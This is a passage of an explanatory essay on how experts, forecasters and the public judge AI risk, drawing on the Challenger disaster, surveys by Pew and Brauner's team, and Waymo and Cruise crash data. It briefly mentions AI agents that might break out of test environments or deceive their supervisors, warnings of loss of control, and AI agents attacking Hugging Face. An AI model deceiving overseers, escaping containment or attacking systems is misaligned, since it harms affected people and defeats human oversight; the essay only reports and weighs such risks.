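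One of their readers saw a problem with that last belief. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions would raise it, or why a policy must make sense if the risk is tiny but need not if it is large. Another reader raised a problem for both sides. A low forecast may assume that governments will take precautions. If governments respond to the low number by doing nothing, the forecast no longer holds.

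Hickman (2024) gives a fuller reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and, before that, for the institute that ran the tournament. She argues that people make claims about the future anyway, and that "negligible" or "very unlikely" mean different things to different readers. Numbers also let people follow how a judgement changes. On Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January, and jumped to 70% on 11 February. Two days before the jump, Al Jazeera had published an article saying that no invasion would happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example supports the case for forecasting, but Hickman chose a success, and wars have precedents, unlike an AI catastrophe.

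She also gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance that AI will help someone shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise that estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today. Carlsmith used the same arithmetic to test his own beliefs. The example supports her case in a way she may not have intended, since nobody could have spotted the contradiction if the sceptic had just said "very unlikely" throughout.

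How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, quoted a doctoral researcher who thinks the probability of doom matters only when it affects specific choices. Suppose a safety measure is worth taking if the risk is above 0.1%. The median specialist and the median superforecaster of 2022 would both support it, although their estimates differ eightfold. If the threshold were 1%, they would give opposite advice. Narayanan and Kapoor could still answer that both medians might be far too high, and no available evidence would rule that out.

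### A thousandfold disagreement at NASA

Experts can disagree widely about the risk of a machine even after they have built, tested and flown it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

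NASA had data on how often rockets failed. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Managers replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that the shuttle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried a crew. The agency's former head of reliability said that "statistics don't count for anything" (IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989)).

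Managers also took comfort from the shuttle's 24 safe flights, which were much weaker evidence than they seemed. If the chance of disaster on each flight was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the shuttle was almost certain to survive all 24. If it was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, the chance was still 79%. The safe flights favoured the managers' figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, whereas the loss of the twenty-fifth flight favoured the engineers' figure by a ratio of 1,000. Any argument that AI must be safe because it has not yet caused a catastrophe is weak for the same reason.

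There had been warnings. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the booster rockets a third of the way through. Officials called this a safety factor of three, because in an experiment a seal failed only when the cut was three times as deep. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode, so any erosion showed that something was wrong.

Even the engineers were probably too hopeful. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, recalculated the early risks using what NASA had learned in 30 years of flights, and found that they barely fell over the first 25 flights. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that she put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12. They calculate that a detailed assessment just before Challenger's last flight would have found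 only about a fifth of the real risk, because nobody appreciated the faults that later destroyed the shuttles Challenger and Columbia. They found a similar shortfall for nuclear reactors, whose cores have melted about four times as often as the first full assessment predicted. In both industries this was the most careful method available, though hindsight can exaggerate how much risk it missed.

Engineers disagreed about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail, and those with the most to lose from a high estimate gave lower ones, so it is too simple to say that engineers were right and managers wrong. Engineers at the manufacturer estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per flight, those at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100.

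### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm

Feynman suggested that NASA managers gave their figure either to reassure the government that funded them or because they sincerely believed it, since they hardly communicated with their engineers. AI companies have a similar reason to play down danger, since frightened customers and legislators are bad for sales. Yann LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist when he co-wrote the Scientific American article that dismissed fears of killer robots. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but readers should know it. Companies may also exaggerate danger to look powerful, as the Quanta article suggested.

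Statements by two researchers in September 2026 counted against the theory that alarm about AI is marketing. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduced a post in which he added, "This is not a marketing stunt," and claimed that executives tone down their fears for the press. The safety researcher Paul Christiano said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (reported in Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

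Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the probability of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, and said he would leave if he did not think his work reduced the danger. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented.

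On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slower pace of AI development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace should slow. A slowdown would cost both companies money, which is some evidence that they are sincere, but one that binds everyone could also protect whoever is ahead. SMARTmania reports that Irving was unimpressed because he thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need one another's agreement, and that any of them could stop on its own.

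All this is strong evidence that the fear is not only for show, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate, because sincere people can be badly calibrated. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and then work with colleagues who agree. Among safety researchers, they say, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. They suspect that forecasting also attracts worried people. Sceptics presumably face similar pressures from their friends, audiences and earlier statements.

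### How much of an expert's estimate is intuition

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize and helped to invent modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. To his credit, he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* quotes both remarks). That caveat applies to most estimates of this risk.

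The answers to the AI Impacts survey show some signs of intuition. Researchers gave a median year of 2042 for machines having an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for every occupation being open to full automation. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so most of the 56-year gap should not exist. Differences in wording may explain part of it, but wording would not so easily sway people who were working from a detailed model of the future. Portfolio adds that the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

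Estimates of the probability of doom are also suspiciously round. Hinton, Nanda and the median survey respondent all gave 10%, and none claims to have calculated it. They may have been influenced by the same arguments or by one another, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Some experts break the question into parts, which makes it easier to see where they rely on intuition. Carlsmith's 5% combined the probability that sufficiently capable AI would exist by 2070 with a risk of about 8% if it did. Forecasters' track record on how fast AI improves suggests they should expect capable systems sooner. But even if such AI were certain to exist by 2070, his total would rise only from 5% to 8%, unless a faster arrival also made it more dangerous. Most of the room for disagreement is in the 8% estimate, and nobody has a track record on that question or the practice that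 skilled intuition requires.

Experience has corrected neither an expert's estimate of a 10% chance of AI catastrophe nor a layperson's gut fear. But the expert can give reasons, and other people can test some of them, for example by checking whether AI agents break out of test environments or deceive their supervisors. When advisers quote a probability of catastrophe, a government will learn more by asking which test results would change it, and by how much, than by averaging it with everyone else's.

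## How public and expert judgements of AI risk differ

Psychologists were comparing how experts and laypeople judge dangerous technologies decades before anyone polled either group about AI. The debate in the 1970s was about reactors and pesticides, but today's surveys of AI researchers and the public use similar methods and share some weaknesses with the earlier work.

### Thirty hazards

In the late 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and their colleagues asked groups of Americans to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, handguns, X-rays and nuclear power. Psychologists call this approach the psychometric model. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with calculating risk from probabilities and losses. The model uses rating scales to record how threatened people feel by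 a danger, which may differ from the size of the danger.

Participants also rated qualities of each hazard, such as how new or controllable it was. The answers fell into two clusters. The first, which the researchers called dread, covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, could kill many people at once and affect people who never agreed to them. The second, which they called unknown risk, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both and bicycles low on both.

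Laypeople ranked nuclear power at or near the top of the list of hazards, while a group of professional risk assessors ranked it much lower. The professionals' ratings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, while laypeople's ratings followed it only loosely. Laypeople estimated that reactors caused few deaths in an ordinary year, but thought that a disastrous year could be far worse.

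Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, while another kills 5,000 people in one year out of 100 and nobody in the other 99. The first kills twice as many people on average, so anyone who equates risk with yearly deaths will rank it as riskier. Someone who fears the second more may know the same facts but mind a catastrophe more than a steady toll.

In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies comparing expert and public judgements of risk and found little good evidence that experts were more accurate. The expert samples were often small. Experts also tended to differ from the laypeople in age, sex and education as well as in knowledge, and few studies checked either group's judgements against a sound independent measure of the danger. Even the close match between experts' ratings and yearly deaths may show only that the experts knew the statistics and took "risk" to mean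 deaths.

There is no table of yearly deaths from AI to check these judgements against, even roughly. A survey can show that researchers and the public disagree about AI, but not which group is closer to the truth.

### One feeling behind two judgements

People who think a technology is risky usually also think it is less useful, even though risk and benefit often go together in practice. Societies tolerate the danger of cars and surgery because both are so useful, and they would not tolerate a dangerous technology with no benefits.

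Slovic and his colleagues explained the pattern by what they called the affect heuristic. People judge both the benefits and the risks of a technology from their overall feeling about it. The better they feel about it, the more useful and safer it seems.

Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues tested this idea in experiments published in 2000. In one, people judged technologies under time pressure, which left less room for analysis, and the link between high perceived risk and low perceived benefit became stronger. In another, people read about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. Those who read that its benefits were great tended to think it less risky, although they had learned nothing new about its risks. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed one judgement and the other changed too.

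If gut fear of machines works this way, it could distort people's estimates of benefits as well as dangers. A guest who shudders at the lobby robot may also conclude that it is bad at greeting people. If a city asked frightened residents to weigh the risks of driverless taxis against their benefits, it could count the same fear twice, once in a higher estimate of the risks and again in a lower estimate of the benefits.

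### Seventy-one possible futures

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, applied the psychometric model to AI. They wrote 71 one-line scenarios of what AI might do within ten years, from promoting innovation to regarding humans as a threat. They surveyed 1,100 members of the public in Germany, recruited by a survey company to resemble the population, and 119 academic AI researchers, 77 of them from Germany.

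Each participant received 15 randomly chosen scenarios and rated on a six-point scale how likely each one was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how good or bad it would be overall. Brauner and colleagues then converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

| Average over all scenarios | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
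| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Usefulness | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, but their average verdict was also slightly negative. The two groups largely agreed about which of the 71 scenarios were better than others. Their average verdicts had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Members of the public who saw more risk in AI usually saw less benefit in it. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts, and a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The affect heuristic would predict this if laypeople relied more on an overall feeling while experts judged risk and benefit more separately.

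Feeling is not the only possible explanation, though. Brauner and colleagues measured all the ratings in one sitting and manipulated none of them, so they cannot show that a feeling caused both the risk and the benefit ratings. Some people may mark the negative end of every scale. AI may really threaten others and offer them little, and their accurate answers would look the same as emotional ones.

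The difference between the groups also disappears when one compares scenarios instead of people. Both groups tended to rate the scenarios they saw as riskier as less useful, with correlations of −0.53 for experts and −0.52 for the public. This is partly because the list includes scenarios, such as AI destroying humanity, that are neither safe nor useful. But the result still counts against the idea that experts separate risk from benefit in a way that the public cannot.

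The ratings probably contain a good deal of feeling. Half the participants in each group finished in under ten minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings, even if they spent no time on the questions about themselves. Brauner and colleagues accept that they captured quick emotional reactions more than careful thought. This makes their results more relevant to gut fear than those of an ordinary poll, although reacting to a sentence about a machine is different from encountering one.

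### Do experts shrug off risk?

Brauner and colleagues also calculated how strongly ratings of usefulness and risk were associated with the overall value people placed on AI. Members of the public who rated AI ten points more useful tended to value it 7.0 points more, and those who rated it ten points riskier tended to value it 3.6 points less. For experts, the figures were 6.2 points more and 2.0 points less. Benefit therefore counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for experts.

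One might conclude that experts like AI better because they take its risks less seriously. The researchers' own equation for the experts suggests otherwise:

value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × usefulness

With the public's average ratings of 34.7 for risk and −5.2 for usefulness, the experts' equation gives a value of −20.1, close to the public's actual average of −19.7. So people who saw as much risk and as little benefit as the public did, but weighed them as the experts do, would be about as negative about AI. The experts' equation gives risk less weight, but its lower starting point offsets this. The groups reach different verdicts mainly because they see different amounts of risk and benefit.

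Several features of the expert sample limit the conclusions it can support. Brauner and colleagues invited about 450 people, starting with their own academic contacts, and asked them to pass the invitation on. They kept the answers of 119 experts, 93 of whom were men, whereas the public sample was fairly evenly split by sex. The experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public sample. The experts answered in English and the public in German. Rowe and Wright's complaint about the older studies therefore applies to this one too.

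Fewer than half of the experts called themselves an expert or a recognised authority. Fifty-one described themselves as well informed and eleven as having basic knowledge. Their field was AI, not accidents or public safety, so they resemble the engineers who design reactors more than the risk assessors of the 1970s.

Each scenario also received only about 25 expert ratings, compared with more than 200 from the public. The experts' averages differed more from one scenario to the next, which Brauner and colleagues take as a sign of more nuanced judgement. Some of that spread must be noise, since averages of 25 ratings vary more by chance than averages of 200.

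### A larger comparison in the United States

A much larger Pew Research Center survey found a gap in the same direction. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults, surveyed in August 2024, with those of 1,013 AI experts, surveyed between August and October that year. The experts were authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences, whose subjects included ethics and policy as well as engineering.

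Among these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. More of the public (35%) than of the experts (20%) thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans in that time, while 46% of the experts and 18% of the public thought this unlikely.

The results allow a rough test of one of Rowe and Wright's objections. Among the experts, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected a positive effect. In an expert group with equal numbers of men and women, the figure would have been about 50%, still three times the public's. Sex therefore explains little of the gap between experts and the public, though differences in education or income might explain more.

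### Four different worries

A person who tells a pollster that AI worries them may be thinking of a machine that escapes control, a criminal with a chatbot, their own job or the company that runs the system. The gap between experts and the public depends heavily on which of these they have in mind. These are some of the ratings that Brauner and colleagues collected:

| AI within ten years | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
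|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans can no longer control it | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| It considers humans a threat | −46.7 | −11.6 | 23.3 | 39.3 |
| It destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Criminals misuse it | 90.5 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
| It favours certain groups of people | 66.7 | 13.0 | 62.3 | 38.2 |
| It destroys many jobs | 56.5 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.7 |
| It drives cars on its own | 60.2 | 68.9 | −11.1 | 36.1 |

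The public was more inclined than the experts to expect machines that act against people, the worry closest to gut fear. The experts considered criminal misuse and favouritism both more likely and riskier than the public did. Each scenario had only about 25 expert answers, so the nine-point gap on criminal misuse could be due to chance, but the gaps on favouritism are much larger. On average, experts see less risk in AI than the public does, but they see more in some of the dangers they consider most probable.

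The public's risk ratings are hard to take literally. Respondents rated the destruction of humanity at 42.3 and AI that supervises people's private lives at 67.1, but few would prefer extinction to surveillance. They probably rated extinction lower because they doubted it would happen, although the survey had a separate question for likelihood. A minister who took these ratings as measures of the size of each harm would get the priorities badly wrong.

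American polls show that people worry about the misuse of AI at least as much as about AI acting on its own. In mid-September 2026, a few days after Amodei called for a slower pace of development, CBS and the polling firm YouGov questioned 2,051 adults. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use it to harm others. Pew's 2024 question about "major harm" did not distinguish the two, so its 35% does not measure how many people fear a machine takeover.

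Pew's two groups differ much more about jobs. McClain and colleagues found that 56% of the public and 25% of experts were highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs, and that 64% of the public and 39% of experts expected it to leave the country with fewer jobs. The German survey seems compatible with these results. Its experts thought it slightly more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, but they also gave the creation of many jobs a likelihood of 16.0, compared with −30.5 from the public. Experts seem to expect AI to do both, whereas the public expects mostly destruction.

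The public and experts distrust companies to a similar degree. In Pew's survey, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among the experts, 60% of those at universities lacked confidence, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

### How opinion has moved since

American concern about AI rose suddenly and then levelled off. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. It was 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the small changes since 2023 may be sampling error.

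The overall share of adults who are more concerned than excited has held steady, but among those under 30 it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56% to 47% over the same period. More adults also expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. That share is now 71%, and it rose most steeply among the under-30s.

In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. But CBS News found that very few wanted to stop AI altogether, because most thought the country needed it to compete and had to develop it faster than China, and expected it to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs.

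These polls all record settled attitudes rather than gut fear, but an overall feeling about AI may still influence the answers. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. A general bad feeling about AI could produce this pattern, but so could a reasonable belief that job losses would make many other things worse.

### Is the public just uninformed?

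Experts know more about AI than the public does. In 2024, 98% of the experts Pew surveyed had used a chatbot, compared with 33% of the public. Experts also thought people encountered AI far more often than people reported. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of worry, worry should fall as people become more familiar with AI.

Americans' concern about AI has so far not fallen as more of them use it. By February 2026, 49% of American adults were using chatbots (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026), but the share who were more concerned than excited had barely changed. This survey and the earlier one may have worded their questions about use differently, but that would not easily explain so large an increase. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll, 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 67% had used it at least a few times in the previous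 month (The Brighter Side of News, *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*). Annenberg's analyst, Shawn Patterson Jr., described the public as paying attention and concerned by what it saw.

Studies of individuals disagree on whether more knowledgeable people are less wary of AI. Brauner and colleagues cite studies in which people with more technical competence trusted AI more, but also one in which people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI. Using a chatbot is in any case a poor way to learn how AI systems fail.

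Ignorance does seem to affect public judgements on particular questions, but if the experts are right, correcting it would sometimes give people new worries. Only 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 62% of Pew's experts. The German public also thought it much less likely than the experts did that AI would favour certain groups of people.

### Different values and different stakes

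Two groups can expect the same outcome and still disagree about whether it would be good. The clearest case is job losses. Experts in the German survey thought it somewhat more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, and the two groups rated the risk almost equally. But the experts rated that future 2.9 overall, about neutral, while the public rated it −33.5. Telling the public what experts expect would not close this gap, because the public already expects much the same.

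Experts and the public are similarly split on driverless cars, though here they also disagree about the danger. Both groups thought the cars likely to arrive within ten years, but the experts gave them an overall value of 50.0 and the public 3.6. Some of the disagreement may be factual, since 51% of Pew's experts but only 19% of the public thought AI would already drive people around better than professional drivers. The groups may also disagree about whether a person ought to be driving, which can't be settled with crash statistics.

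Experts and the public may judge AI differently because of their circumstances as well as their values. Among Pew's experts, 76% thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. The experts have good reason to think so, since they earn their living from AI. Brauner and colleagues asked about personal risk, so a researcher who rated it low and a translator who rated it high could both have been correct. Brauner's survey also asked about risk to society, but those answers were left out of the analysis because they closely matched the answers about personal risk. This suggests that people may judge the danger to everyone partly by the danger to themselves, and experts appear to do this too.

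Earlier research on other technologies supports an explanation based on values. Brauner and colleagues describe a comparison of 375 laypeople and 46 experts on nanotechnology, in which differences in knowledge did not fully explain the gap between the groups. They also describe work on nuclear waste that found attitudes and moral values more important than knowledge. They contrast these cases with hurricanes and cyclones, where experts and residents of high-risk areas often largely agree. These residents know from experience what a storm can do, and they and the forecasters both want to protect homes from damage.

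### Different trust

Distrust of companies explains less of the gap between expert and public optimism about AI than one might expect. In Pew's survey, 60% of university experts lacked confidence in companies, compared with 59% of the public. Yet 55% of these experts expected AI to be good for the country, more than three times the public's share, so at least some were optimistic about AI despite distrusting the companies building it.

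Among the public, 63% said they would never trust AI to make important decisions for them, while about half of the experts thought they eventually would. Experts were also less likely to say they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives (46%, compared with 59% of the public). People dreaded nuclear power partly because they felt unable to control it, and they may dread AI for the same reason. This is a guess, because neither Pew nor Brauner and colleagues measured dread directly.

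Of the three explanations, different values and stakes best fit the evidence on jobs, and ignorance explains some specific mistakes. Distrust of companies does little to explain why the public and experts differ, but it helps explain something they have in common.

### Where they agree

About six in ten American adults and 56% of Pew's experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Most Democrats (64%) and Republicans (55%) shared this concern. Similar shares of experts (57%) and the public (55%) wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives.

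Among both experts and the public, 55% were highly concerned about biased decisions, and about two-thirds or more were highly concerned that AI would give people inaccurate information. Elections were one area where experts were more pessimistic than the public, with 61% of experts expecting AI to have a negative effect, compared with 50% of the public.

Both groups wanted the government to act, but in 2024, 62% of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively. By early 2026, the public's share had risen to 67%, according to The Next Web. Fewer people distrusted companies (59% in both years) than distrusted the government, but the public still wanted the government to step in. CBS News found in September 2026 that people tended not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly on their own, and that more wanted the government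 to restrict AI development than to promote it.

The expert data behind this agreement are two years old. McClain and colleagues finished surveying experts before the 2024 presidential election and long before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The AI Impacts survey suggests that researchers had already become more worried by the end of 2024. Comparing the public's views in 2026 with experts' views in 2024 would therefore confuse differences between the groups with changes over time.

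The public and academics can both want more regulation but disagree about what it should cover, so the same law could disappoint both groups. The German ratings suggest that rules based on the public's expectations would pay more attention to machines escaping human control, while rules based on the academics' expectations would start with criminals and with systems that favour some groups over others.

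## Machines that were feared too much or too little

Only a machine's record can show whether people were right to fear it, but people who cite such records usually pick the cases that suit them. Those who think the public panics about AI cite the chatbots that supposedly invented a secret language, while those who distrust software companies cite the radiation machine that burned its patients.

Suppose a country uses 1,000 software systems (the figures here are invented). People fear 100 of them, of which 10 turn out to be harmful, and never think about the other 900, of which 45 turn out to be harmful. One author could write an accurate book about the 90 false alarms, and another could write one about the 45 misses. Neither book would show that the feared systems were twice as likely to be harmful (10% compared with 5%). Nobody writes books about the 855 harmless systems that people never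 feared, but that comparison requires counting them too.

Famous cases can show how people come to fear a machine too much or too little, but not how often they do. Driverless cars are a better test than most because at least one operator publishes the miles its cars drive without incident as well as their crashes.

### How many people are afraid of driverless cars

AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks drivers how they feel about riding in a self-driving vehicle. In its 2025 survey, 61% were afraid, 26% were unsure and 13% said they would trust the car, according to InsideEVs. Kelley Blue Book reports that the survey sampled 888 adults, with a margin of error of 4.4 points, and that 53% would not choose to ride in a robotaxi.

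The share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars had jumped from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, as Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reported. It was 66% in 2024, according to Carey's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future*. If the samples were of similar size, the jump was too large to be chance, but the fall from 66% to 61% could be. More than three-quarters of drivers were afraid in 2017, but older figures are little help with the long-term trend because AAA changed its method in 2020. Its *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warned against direct comparisons with earlier years.

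People don't seem to object to all driverless vehicles. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways over those years, but less comfortable with robotaxis. Their most frequent concern was a malfunction, which is a reason for discomfort and not just a gut reaction.

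People who have ridden in a driverless car tend to fear it less. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% of adults would be uncomfortable riding in one. Among the few who had done so, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Bold people are more likely to try a robotaxi, so the ride may explain only part of this difference. A Cox Automotive survey comes closer to measuring the ride's effect because it asked riders whether their own view had changed, and 83% said it had improved. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) adds that 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi would want it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver.

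Some of the reluctance is about economic harm rather than safety. Researchers in San Diego analysed the answers of 4,631 American adults and found that about 85% expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs and 46% expected them to widen the income gap. According to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026), people who knew more about the cars were more willing to ride in them but also more likely to expect these harms.

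### What the crash records show

The best crash data come from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is by Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and divides the crashes into eleven types (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026). The cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%. For crashes with a serious or fatal injury, the reduction was 85%, but the interval was wider, from 39% to 99%, because there were few such crashes.

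Waymo has since published figures for nearly five times the distance, 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For serious or fatal injuries the reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. These are some of the injury crashes by type, regardless of who was at fault:

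| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The ranges in the last column are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes using the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for rare events. They would be somewhat wider if they included the uncertainty in the human figure. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, perhaps because a car has little control over what hits it from behind.

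A company that measures its own safety has an interest in the result and must make many choices that can affect it. For instance, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records, and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction makes Waymo look a little better, but the reduction is large either way. Operators must also report their crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check which crashes Waymo counted.

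The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside research body funded by insurers, has now made its own comparison. It had people read the crash reports and keep only crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Allowing for chance in a count of 64, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. According to Carrier Management (2026), Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

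Estimates of Waymo's safety in San Francisco depend heavily on the method. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. The IIHS figure includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark to match the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which can be more dangerous than the average street.

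Another objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than the average car. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles addressed this by also comparing Waymo with drivers of recent models that have modern safety equipment. As *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises it, injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of those newer cars.

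None of this shows whether the cars kill fewer people. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American roads. If a fleet were exactly that deadly, its chance of driving *N* million miles without a death would be e^(−*N*/92), which falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. A company would therefore need that many miles without a death to show with the usual 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has driven almost that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo was not to blame, but the crash still counts in this comparison because the death rate for human drivers also includes crashes that involved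 blameless drivers.

The results also apply only to Waymo and the places where its cars were studied. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. Its president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale," and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal monitoring.

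In Phoenix, the fear of being injured by a Waymo is fairly clearly a false alarm, at least when the alternative is a human driver. But AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, and other companies' cars may be much less safe.

### The Cruise collision

One of those other companies was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran into her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the side of the road, as Cruise had designed it to do after a minor collision. It dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

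A human driver might well have hit her too, but few people who had just run over a pedestrian would drive on without checking where she was. The software could not recognise that she was under the car, and nobody would have learned of this fault from an average crash rate, however good.

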